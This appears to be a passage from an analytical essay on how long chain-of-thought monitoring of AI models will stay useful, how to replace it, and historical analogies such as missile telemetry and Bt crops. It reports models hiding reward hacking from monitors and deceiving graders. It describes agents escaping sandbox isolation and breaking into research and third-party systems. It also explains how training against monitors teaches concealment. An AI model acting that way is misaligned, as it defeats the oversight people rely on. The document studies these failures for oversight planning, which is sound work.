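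If a rival could permanently take the lab's customers during the delay and wipe out the lab's whole gain, waiting would be worth 2.8 × (1 − r), where r is the chance of that happening. Adopting now would be better if r exceeded about 64 per cent. It is easy to overestimate r, because a rival may well adopt the architecture without the lab losing the market through one period's delay. Losing customers to a rival would also harm society much less than it would harm the lab.

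Delaying the new architecture delays defences, which harms society. If the architecture would help hospitals find flaws in their software, for example, attackers may exploit some of those flaws during the delay, and nobody can undo the harm. A government should count such harm as a disadvantage of waiting, even if the lab doesn't.

### When the probabilities are guesses

Nobody can know that the monitor has a 40 per cent chance of success, but the decision does not depend much on the exact figure, since waiting is better than adopting now whenever the chance is below 62.5 per cent. The size of the loss matters more, because the lab should adopt now if the loss from adopting without a monitor is below 12 instead of 15.

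Environmental economists found something similar in a study of Costa Rican forests, which the OECD chapter describes. Quasi-option value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than estimating the forests' ordinary values correctly. A lab with time to improve only one estimate should probably choose the estimate of how much harm an unmonitored model could do.

A lab that doesn't trust any probabilities could compare worst cases instead. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* studies this rule and finds results similar in kind to the standard ones but different in size. In the example, the worst result of adopting now is −5. The worst result of waiting is 0 for a lab that is certain to refuse a failed monitor, but −8 for one that might not. Even without probabilities, then, the case for waiting depends on whether the lab is certain to refuse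 a failed monitor.

### How reversible the real losses are

The example treats adoption as completely irreversible, but in practice reversibility is a matter of degree. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* suggests asking whether the effects would fade on their own if people stopped adding to them, and whether people could deliberately reverse them.

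The cost of going back can be added to the example. Suppose that the lab adopts now, the monitor fails, and the lab returns to readable reasoning after one period. It keeps the 3 it gained by not waiting, but pays R for retraining and for any harm done in the meantime. Adopting now is then worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (3 − R) = 5.8 − 0.6R

If R is below 5, the lab should adopt now and go back if necessary. If R is between 5 and 8, the lab should wait, even though it would go back after bad news if it adopted now. Above 8, going back is worse than living with the loss, so the choice is irreversible in practice. This again assumes that the lab acts on bad news. A lab that would adopt the architecture despite a failed monitor would probably also keep it despite one.

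R may be fairly low when a model still writes out its reasoning but the text has become less informative. Bakker and Anwar summarise their retraining method as recovering "most or all" of the lost monitorability, but the recovery was smaller in some of their tests. They trained one model to shorten its reasoning, which lowered its monitorability, and then retrained it on graduate-level science questions. It recovered 56 per cent of the average loss on similar questions, 42 per cent on a broader set of subjects and 24 per cent on competition mathematics. In all three cases it kept more than 70 per cent of the savings from shorter reasoning.

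Another of their models had learned to cheat on coding tasks and hide it from a monitor. Before retraining, it cheated 86 per cent of the time and the monitor caught 1.4 per cent of the cheating. With the full method, it cheated 27 per cent of the time and the monitor caught 37 per cent, with few false alarms. Undetected cheating fell from about 85 to about 17 per cent of attempts, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained.

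These models all reasoned in text, so the results do not show that a lab could recover readable reasoning after moving to a latent architecture. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it could. The paper describes a model trained in stages, each of which replaced another written step with a latent one. The measured faithfulness of its reasoning fell most on problems with no written steps left. Postponing one stage by six passes through the training data delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Supervising the latent steps directly raised the final faithfulness score from 0.10 to 0.30. The loss seems to come from removing the written steps, so further training without changing the architecture may recover only part of it.

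Researchers can translate some latent reasoning back into text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a method that partially recovers the intermediate calculations of two research models, COCONUT and CODI, but the method was designed for mathematics. The paper also cites work that detected misaligned reasoning in a deliberately compromised latent model whose output looked fine. Methods like these could become the replacement monitor in the example, but they don't restore the lab's old tool.

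The lab could instead return to an older model that reasons in text, if it still has the weights and can run them. It would lose the capability gained since then, and that loss grows with each generation built on the new design. R could therefore be below 5 soon after adoption and above 8 a few years later.

Human testing and review are easier to bring back in some respects. Longer testing windows are easier to restore than measurements of how long people take to do very long tasks, and a company that stopped reading most of its code can hire reviewers. But the reviewers will need time to understand a system largely written by AI, and much unread code will already be in use.

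Letting a reporting rule lapse can leave a gap in reporting, even though such a rule seems the easiest tool to restore because the government can reissue the same text. California's law took effect about a year after the federal reporting requirement ended, and it imposed different duties. A new rule could require developers to provide records of training runs from the gap, but only if they had kept them.

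Reinstating a rule also does not restore the conditions that made it useful. A later law cannot recall model weights that people downloaded while there was no rule. Training would also have become more efficient in the meantime, so the old threshold would be too high to cover the same capabilities.

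## Dividing effort between using, prolonging and replacing a tool

A lab that may be unable to restore a tool once it stops working has to decide, while the tool still works, how much effort to put into using it, keeping it working and building its successor. These activities compete less than they seem to, because each draws mainly on a different resource. Using a monitor takes computing power to run it and staff to answer its warnings. Keeping it working means giving up some designs and training methods that would make the AI system perform better. Building a replacement takes researchers and a lot of time.

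In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the 2025 paper, Korbak urged developers to take advantage of readable reasoning and to try to make it last longer. Korbak thought most policies for preserving it involve complicated trade-offs, but measuring monitorability and using the results in training and deployment decisions seemed to have no significant downside.

### Using the tool while it works

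Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of misbehaviour today, this rate halves every 12 months, and the lab doesn't want to rely on the monitor once the rate drops below 50 per cent. The monitor reaches that floor after

12 × log2(80/50) ≈ 8.1 months

If a monitor is expected to work for less than nine months, a lab that takes three months to extend it to all its systems loses more than a third of that time, including the months when the monitor would have caught the most. The same delay would hardly matter with a permanent tool.

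An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows the harm that can result from leaving part of a company's AI work unmonitored. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit flaws in software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the models got around the controls isolating them from the internet, then broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Mostly they were trying to cheat on their test questions. An inquiry by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments were involved over one week (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

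OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors on many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. When it later reviewed the records, it found that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat generous because OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour, and the July version might have been slower. But OpenAI's technical report describes the models as highly explicit in their reasoning, even about trying to deceive the automated graders, so a monitor without those improvements would probably have detected something.

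Wider monitoring might not have stopped the incident. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, responders traced it to an evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. A lab therefore has to budget for both the monitor and people with the duty and authority to act on warnings.

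OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra-class models, it requires this monitoring for all tool use. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a problem. After the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Dangerous activity could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone meets the targets.

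How soon a weakening monitor stops being useful depends on what the lab wants to catch. A monitor with only a 1 in 100 chance of catching each misbehaving agent, independent of the others, would almost certainly catch at least one of 1,200. Real misses would not be independent, because agents built on the same model tend to reason alike. Even so, a declining monitor should stay useful longer against large, conspicuous incidents than against one agent making a single bad decision.

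Heavy use also produces evidence that can persuade decision-makers. Logs of the agents' actions would have shown a break-in, but the reasoning also showed that some agents recognised they were probably exceeding their permission and carried on, which makes it harder to dismiss the incident as a misunderstanding about the rules. Afterwards OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security and safety, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It is hard to know how much the reasoning text contributed, because a break-in at another company might have led to the same decisions without it.

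The reasoning text also helps researchers study how misbehaviour develops. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. It found that complex forms of cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during the run, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Researchers can do such work years later, but only if the lab keeps the records, because nobody can recreate them. Storing reasoning therefore costs little and gets lasting value from a temporary tool.

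### Use that wears the monitor out

Reading a model's reasoning does not change the model, but Baker and colleagues showed that training on a monitor's verdict can teach it to hide its intentions. Taylor and colleagues advise labs to keep a signal out of training, and that signal can then serve as an independent check.

Suppose a model cheats in 10 per cent of its runs, and monitors A and B each catch 80 per cent of the cheating without false alarms, so each flags 8 per cent of runs. The lab trains the model against A until A flags only 0.4 per cent. If B, which the lab kept out of training, also falls to 0.4 per cent, the model now probably cheats in about 0.5 per cent of runs. If B still flags 6 per cent, the model cheats in about 7.5 per cent of runs and has learned to get past A. Without B, the lab could not tell these two cases apart, because A flags 0.4 per cent of runs in both.

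This works only if A and B have different weaknesses. If both read the chain of thought, training against A might teach the model to leave its intentions out of the text, and B would stop flagging runs too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend held-out signals that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the training signals. OpenAI's response to the incident roughly fits this advice. The company is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for how it does a task, including for stopping safely when the task is impossible. As long as those graders judge only actions and answers, the reasoning remains available as a check on them.

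Labs will also want to use a held-out monitor such as B to decide which models to keep, which causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose each training attempt has a 30 per cent chance of producing an honest model, a 60 per cent chance of producing a cheater that B detects, and a 10 per cent chance of producing a cheater that B misses. If the lab starts afresh until a model passes, it has a 25 per cent chance of ending up with an undetected cheater (10/(30 + 10)). That is a serious risk, but more attempts do not raise it, whereas continued training against B would keep pushing the model towards cheating that B misses.

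In practice, researchers look at what the held-out monitor caught and change the training between attempts, which gradually makes the monitor part of the training process. A lab that consults the monitor every week should expect it to lose value faster than one that consults it only before major decisions. Safety monitoring during a run is harder to limit, since ignoring an alert to keep the monitor informative would defeat the purpose of monitoring. But the lab can stop a dangerous run without using the alert to train the next model.

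### The gap before a replacement is ready

The monitor described earlier reaches its floor in 8.1 months. Suppose a replacement needs 20 person-years of work, which would take 10 people 24 months or 15 people 16 months. Suppose also that the lab might be able to double the monitor's half-life to 24 months, for example by giving up training methods that make the reasoning less informative. If it succeeded, the monitor would reach its floor after 16.3 months.

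| Staff on the replacement | Half-life of old monitor | Old monitor reaches floor | Replacement ready | Months without cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 months | 8.1 months | 24 months | 15.9 |
| 15 | 12 months | 8.1 months | 16 months | 7.9 |
| 10 | 24 months | 16.3 months | 24 months | 7.7 |
| 15 | 24 months | 16.3 months | 16 months | 0 |

The lab closes the gap only if it uses 15 people rather than 10 and also doubles the half-life, and even then it has only about eight days to spare. If the replacement also needed a fixed four-month trial, this plan would leave a gap of 3.7 months.

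Five extra people would be almost equally useful in either role. If they joined the replacement team, the gap would fall from 15.9 months to 7.9. If they could double the old monitor's half-life instead, it would fall to 7.7. The risks differ, though. More researchers will normally speed up a replacement at least a little, while trying to prolong the monitor may achieve nothing if capability growth is causing its decline. But the replacement may turn out not to work, and a lab that has prolonged its old monitor then has more time to try something else.

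If a lab doesn't prolong the old monitor's use, starting the replacement earlier is a more dependable way to close the gap than adding staff. The 15-person team would have avoided the gap by starting about eight months sooner, although the old monitor still seemed to be working well then and few managers would have seen the need. A team of about 30 could also close the gap by finishing in eight months, but only if the work divided perfectly. Research rarely does, because new staff need training and some experiments depend on the results of others.

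"Without cover" means that the monitor is below the lab's chosen floor. It would still catch about 32 per cent of misbehaviour after 16 months and 20 per cent after 24, so a lab short of time may want to lower the floor. With a floor of 40 per cent, the old monitor would last 12 months and the 15-person team's gap would shrink to four months, but the model would be no safer. Lowering the floor is reasonable only if another safeguard makes up for what the monitor misses.

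### Whether the replacements would fail for the same reasons

Activation monitoring, the most developed alternative, uses a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. To build the simplest version, a linear probe, researchers record these states when the model behaves well and when it behaves badly, then find a weighted sum of the numbers that separates the two. Running a probe takes little computation.

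As models get better at solving problems without a written chain of thought, probes should hold up better than monitors that read text, because the reasoning still happens in the model's internal states, where a probe can measure it. Those states would also remain if models moved to latent reasoning, although researchers might have to fit new probes to a different kind of network.

Both tools could also decline for other reasons. Training against a probe could teach a model to misbehave without producing the pattern that the probe detects. Heavy reinforcement learning may also change how a model represents ideas, making probes harder to build. Taylor wants researchers to measure this drift, partly to find out whether it makes white-box methods less effective.

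Probes also depend on readable text, though less obviously. Researchers need examples they know are misbehaviour, and today they can often identify one because the model wrote that it intended to cheat. Without informative text, they would have to rely on cases where the actions alone are incriminating, or on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Examples from either source might not resemble the subtle cases a lab most wants to catch. A lab that plans to depend on probes in 2028 should therefore be collecting labelled examples now.

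Developers also train models to be honest about their own conduct. In a "confession", a model describes what it did wrong, including things its answer may not reveal. Pachocki lists confessions among the ideas OpenAI is actively pursuing. According to Taylor, most of these approaches are at an early stage, but many of the interviewed experts thought that with enough effort they could become central to oversight as models need to write out less of their reasoning.

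Honesty training can still work after a change of architecture, since a model that reasons in numbers can still report in words. Evaluation gaming is a greater threat to it. Taylor notes that the abilities a model uses to game tests can also help it game training, by giving the rewarded answer without acquiring the intended habit. A model also cannot confess to a trait it does not know it has. For now, researchers can check confessions against the model's reasoning text. If a lab waits until that text is uninformative to start relying on confessions, it will have lost one of the best ways to check them.

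The choice of replacement should therefore depend on why the current tool is failing. If models need less text, activation monitoring looks like the better investment. If the lab's own training is teaching models to hide things, the lab should change the training first, because the same habits could ruin either replacement. The cause of Astra's decline is still disputed, so the labs have good reason to fund both replacements and keep at least one out of training.

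### When to do the work

*The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (Ord, 2014) explains why some safety work is worth more when done early and some when done late. People working far in advance are "nearsighted": they cannot see the details of the problem and may solve the wrong one. But early work can change a field's direction, train people and attract others. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding staff at the end cannot make up for a late start.

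Building a monitor for a latent-reasoning model that does not exist yet is clearly nearsighted, because researchers could spend years on a method that does not fit the eventual design. Collecting labelled examples, storing reasoning and training staff carry much less of this risk, since almost any replacement would benefit from them. A lab unsure what its future models will look like can start with these and move people to a specific method later, as long as it does not use the uncertainty as an excuse to postpone the whole project.

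Cook and Corlouer (2022) studied a similar question for philanthropists in *The Optimal Timing of Spending on AGI Safety Work*. They concluded that funders should collectively spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35 per cent, depending largely on when they expect very capable AI. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3 per cent. Unspent money in their model earns returns, whereas unused computing time on a monitor earns nothing and the monitor gets worse. The case for using a temporary oversight tool early is therefore stronger than the case for spending philanthropic money early.

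AI itself could do much of the later work. *AI for AI Safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to help greatly with safety but people can still control them, and argues for slowing progress to stay there longer. Readable reasoning makes that period more useful. An AI that wanted to sabotage a safety project could produce work with a subtle flaw that reviewers might miss in the result but notice in the reasoning. This is another reason to use today's models heavily for alignment research while people can still read their reasoning.

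*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI systems able to replace all of a company's human researchers will arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A project to build a replacement tool, started this month, would finish in April 2028 with 15 people and in December 2028 with 10. If the forecast is right and the project relies on human labour alone, the new tool will be finished after the systems it was supposed to oversee have arrived.

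METR estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. If progress in the coverage example doubled in speed and the monitor declined twice as fast, the monitor would reach its floor after 4.1 months. If AI also doubled the speed of the replacement work, 15 people would finish in eight months, and the gap would be 3.9 months instead of 7.9. But models would improve as much in those 3.9 months as they would have in the original 7.9. If AI did not speed up the replacement work at all, the gap would grow to 11.9 months. Whether AI assistance helps or harms oversight therefore depends on how much it speeds up safety research compared with capability research, which labs can influence by how they divide their AI labour between the two.

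### Slowing development

The remaining option is to slow the progress that makes the tools less effective. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that companies should slow down enough to proceed safely, but considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first (Amodei, 2026). One proposal is a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

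Anthropic has begun with smaller steps. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the main reasons were better security for the model's weights and better alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones, a wait that could become longer.

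The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled how much these measures would help. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate how waiting periods would affect the arrival of superintelligence. They explain that a wait slows progress only modestly because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

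| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

These estimates assume that developers keep to the waiting period throughout the transition to much more powerful AI. They come from the same model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland describes the figures for the longer wait as highly uncertain.

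The pretraining delay may help preserve readable reasoning more than the 2 to 3 days suggest. Pachocki cites better pretraining as one reason for the decline in monitorability, and the delay postpones Anthropic's next pretrained model by the full six weeks. The company's researchers therefore have about six more weeks to prepare for that model, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule by other routes. They will lose some of this benefit if they use the time to find better training methods, because the delayed model could then need written reasoning less than one trained in November would have.

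In the coverage example, stopping the old monitor's decline for six weeks would reduce the 15-person team's gap from 7.9 months to about 6.5. How people spend the delay could matter more than its length. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 of the company's staff are moving to safety work. In six weeks, a hundred people supply about 11.5 person-years, over half of what the replacement in the example needs. They could not all work productively on one monitor, and Anthropic's stated priorities are broader, but moving staff continues to help after the delay ends.

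A waiting period could also give testers time. annawang (2026) proposes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that a company use a new model only for safety tests until a fixed number of days after filing a fingerprint of its exact weights with an auditor. The minimum would start at 10 days and might rise to 90 as more capable models develop problems that take longer to find. METR says a time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so Anthropic's 14 days would allow little more than one, whereas 90 days would let testers repeat evaluations and follow up on odd results. The wait would help oversight much less if the company left its testers idle or gave them no access to the model.

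Lifland welcomes waiting periods but thinks the proposals fall far short of what is necessary. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland reads Amodei's essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States is probably enough. Lifland expects that reducing the risks that far would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

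In Amodei's earlier essay, the aim of pacing was to gain perhaps a year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that the present proposals would not achieve this. In the example, if the old monitor stopped declining for a year, the 15-person team's gap would close, but the 10-person team would still go nearly four months without adequate monitoring. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress in general. A lab that refused to train stronger models without adequate monitoring would have to slow down anyway if it had neglected the replacement, and the fewer researchers it had assigned to that work, the longer it would have to wait.

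## Learning from earlier tools and advantages that expired

Governments, farmers and intelligence agencies have depended on tools and advantages that somebody warned would not last. Five such cases are documented well enough to show who gave the warning, how people responded and what happened. Missile telemetry and wiretapping are the most similar to reading a model's reasoning, because the overseer relied on signals that somebody else produced for other purposes.

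### Missile telemetry

A long-range missile on a test flight radios measurements of its performance to engineers on the ground. These signals are called telemetry, and during the Cold War the United States intercepted them from Soviet missiles. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016) describes a receiving system on Shemya Island, Alaska, which collected data from missiles landing on the Kamchatka peninsula. The signals helped analysts estimate a missile's range, accuracy and the weight it could carry.

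Acceleration was especially informative because it equals thrust divided by mass, so a sudden rise at constant thrust means the missile has dropped something. If a 3,000-kilogram stage releases a 300-kilogram warhead, its acceleration rises by about 11 per cent. An analyst who counted the jumps could estimate how many warheads the missile carried.

The Soviet Union could end this access by encrypting the signals. SALT I, the 1972 arms agreement, banned deliberate concealment from "national technical means", each country's own satellites and sensors, but it did not mention telemetry. In the late 1970s Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, argued that the United States could not be confident of Soviet compliance with a new treaty unless the treaty banned encryption. According to a press report of the time, *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, some of Turner's colleagues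 thought his position exaggerated the importance of the data and reduced the chances of a treaty.

In December 1978 the American secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, negotiated the point with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (Vance, 1978) reported that Gromyko had not withdrawn a Soviet assertion that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. A day later Gromyko accepted modified wording. Vance also said that the encryption practice of 29 July would impede verification, and *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (Vance, 1978) records only that Gromyko did not contradict him. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* reports that the Soviet Union encrypted data from a test of its heaviest missile in December, while the talks were under way.

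SALT II, which the two countries signed in June 1979, allowed encryption except "whenever such denial impedes verification". That exception was very hard to enforce because the United States could not show that encryption impeded verification without revealing which data it needed and could not get. When it complained about tests of a later missile, the SS-25, Soviet officials asked for those details. The Americans refused because the answer would have exposed the limits of their receivers. In an interview in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an American official who turned against the treaty called the clause a "Catch 22".

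The US Senate never ratified SALT II, though both governments said they would respect it. In a 1984 report to Congress (Reagan Library), the Reagan administration found that Soviet encryption on new missiles deliberately impeded verification. Reagan abandoned the treaty in 1986 and gave encryption as one of the reasons (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation).

The next attempt, the START I treaty, worked better. In declassified advice on the treaty, released by the National Reconnaissance Office, American officials called the data they could collect "adequate but not robust". They wanted the Soviet Union at least to keep its existing transmission power and signal characteristics, and they recommended exchanging tapes. The treaty, signed in July 1991, banned encryption with a few narrow exceptions, so neither side had to prove that a particular signal mattered.

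According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, a country that tested a missile had to hand over tapes of all the telemetry, a description of the data format and a profile of the missile's acceleration within 50 days of the flight. It could encrypt tests of retired missile types, and up to two flights a year of one existing type. Even then, it could encrypt only data about the front section, and only after that section had separated. Some warheads recorded data on board during re-entry, when hot gas blocked their radio signals. They had to broadcast some of that data afterwards if they could, which helped the other side check that the tapes were authentic.

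START I was in force from December 1994 to December 2009. Its successor, New START, kept much less of its telemetry sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* says that the two countries could exchange telemetry up to five times a year but in practice did so once. The treaty's telemetry annex, published by the Department of Defense, let a country hide the signals from any launch it did not plan to share. An article in The Daily Signal objected that Russia would probably share data from ageing missiles and withhold data from tests of new ones.

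That weakness mattered less than it would have in 1979. START I attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. New START counted the warheads actually on the missiles, using declarations that inspectors could check on one missile per visit. None of its limits required telemetry to monitor, so the telemetry exchange survived mainly to provide general transparency.

The newer tools then failed along with the old one. Russia, which had already stopped accepting inspections, announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, and ended its data declarations and notifications. In June the United States said it would stop providing telemetry too, according to Reuters' *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023). The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) records no exchange in 2024. Inspections, declarations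 and telemetry are technically different, but all three depended on Russian cooperation.

The State Department could still fall back on satellites and other national technical means. With these, it could say with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads in 2024, but it could not rule out a small excess for part of the year.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the treaty had a ten-year term and could be extended by up to five years, so both governments had known since 2011 that it might end in February 2026. They still had no successor ready. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* says that American officials were calling that month for talks that would include China as well as Russia.

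The most encouraging part of this history for AI is that START I kept a rival's missile signals readable for 15 years, after a vaguer rule had failed. But missile engineers still needed telemetry from their tests, however good the missiles became. START I did not require any particular measurements, and it hardly had to, because a country that took none would learn little from its own tests. A rule against disguising written reasoning would not help with a newer AI model that hardly needs to write any. Outsiders also received missile signals directly and could compare them with the tapes, but they usually see a model's full reasoning only if the developer shows it to them.

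### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949. This was an advantage over rivals rather than a means of oversight, but American officials had to decide whether to give up a temporary lead in exchange for lasting control. An AI developer or country with a lead faces the same choice.

The scientists who knew the work best predicted the end of the American nuclear monopoly well. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, told the secretary of war that any country with good technical resources could catch up in three or four years. The Franck Report, written in June 1945 by scientists working on the bomb in Chicago, also estimated three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years.

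The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Spies helped, but the historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without them. American intelligence did worse than the early forecasts despite having more recent information. In July 1949, the CIA put the most probable date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953.

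In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, published a plan for international control of atomic energy. The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspectors could not police national atomic industries, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also help make bombs and the difference lies largely in the owner's intentions. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. This would make inspectors' job much easier, because any country caught mining uranium for itself would be breaking the rules, whatever reason it gave.

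Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to present the American proposal, took a modified version to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, which the great powers could not veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working. Five days later Gromyko, then the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and work out controls separately. A UN commission approved the American approach in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

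The order of the steps was an obstacle. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before it had any way to check what others were building. Current proposals for AI agreements also have to settle who gives something up first.

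The monopoly's short life also weakened the American offer. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and if he refused the offer, he could expect to end the American advantage within a few years. Some historians blame Baruch's terms for its failure, especially those on the veto. Holloway doubts that a different American policy would have persuaded Stalin to do without a bomb. If he is right, the United States did not miss an opportunity in 1946.

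American officials did prepare for the end of the monopoly in a more modest way. In 1947 they gave the air force the job of detecting foreign nuclear tests, and by 1949 its aircraft were collecting dust at high altitude. On 3 September one of them picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test, which Truman announced 20 days later. The CIA's forecast was wrong by almost four years, but the detection system worked because its designers had not waited for the forecast date.

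AI differs from the bomb in what an agreement could control. Making a bomb took uranium and enormous plants, which an international authority could in principle have owned. Training a frontier model also takes large, visible facilities, but the finished model can be copied onto a portable drive. The nuclear monopoly also benefited only the United States, whereas keeping models' reasoning readable benefits a developer's competitors and the public too. A developer who proposes an agreement to keep reasoning readable is therefore offering rivals more than Baruch could.

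### Insect-resistant crops

Bt crops contain genes from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, that make the plants poisonous to certain insects. When American farmers began planting Bt cotton in 1996, entomologists already expected insects to become resistant. Diamondback moths in Hawaii had become resistant to the same bacterium after farmers sprayed it on vegetables.

The US Environmental Protection Agency therefore required farmers to plant some ordinary cotton nearby, called a refuge, to keep alive some insects that the toxin could kill. The strategy was designed for cases where an insect survives on Bt cotton only if it inherits resistance from both parents. If one gene copy in 1,000 confers resistance, about one insect in a million has two such copies, so roughly 100 out of 100 million caterpillars in Bt fields would survive. Without a refuge, these survivors mate with each other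 and all their offspring are resistant. If a refuge supplies 100,000 ordinary moths, about 999 in every 1,000 of the survivors' matings are with ordinary moths, and the toxin kills the offspring because they have only one resistant copy.

Pink bollworm, a caterpillar that eats cotton seeds, shows how much the outcome can vary. In Arizona, farmers planted refuges and resistance stayed rare for ten years. In 2006, officials there began letting farmers plant Bt cotton without refuges, and aircraft released huge numbers of sterile moths so that the few wild survivors would mostly have no offspring. In 2018, the US Department of Agriculture declared the pest eradicated from the country's commercial cotton. A 2021 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues concluded from simulations that neither method alone would have achieved this.

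India approved Bt cotton in 2002 and required refuges, but few farmers planted them. Researchers found resistant pink bollworms in 2008 samples from Gujarat. By then India had approved cotton with two toxins, and by about 2014 the insect was resistant to both. In a 2019 comparison of the United States, China and India, Tabashnik and Yves Carrière attributed much of the difference in outcomes to refuges.

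Indian farmers also often had longer growing seasons, which let the insects produce more generations each year, and India had no large programme to release sterile moths. The refuge rule worked where the biology suited it and farmers complied, but refuges have failed in the United States too. In Iowa, a beetle called the western corn rootworm had become resistant to one kind of Bt maize by 2009, partly because that maize contained too little toxin to kill insects with only one copy of a resistance gene.

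Antibiotics pose a similar problem. In his Nobel lecture in December 1945, Alexander Fleming warned that doses too small to kill bacteria could make them resistant to penicillin. The patient who takes an unnecessary course gets any benefit from it, and everyone shares the loss when the drug stops working.

Training against a monitor resembles planting only Bt cotton, since both remove the cases that the tool catches and leave the ones it misses. Keeping a second monitor out of training serves some of the same purpose as a refuge of ordinary cotton. But a refuge works because ordinary moths breed with resistant ones and dilute resistance in the next generation, and nothing similar happens to a model that has learned to hide its intentions. Farmers also share one insect population, so a careless farmer can ruin a neighbour's crop, whereas a lab that trains against its monitor mainly damages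 its ability to oversee its own models.

Arizona's second stage may be the more useful precedent. Officials spent a decade protecting the toxin's effectiveness, then used it as heavily as they could to eradicate the pink bollworm. Once the pest was gone, they could stop worrying about resistance. A lab could similarly use readable reasoning intensively to develop a replacement monitor, but it will have no equivalent of eradication to aim for, because each new model needs oversight.

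### Wiretapping

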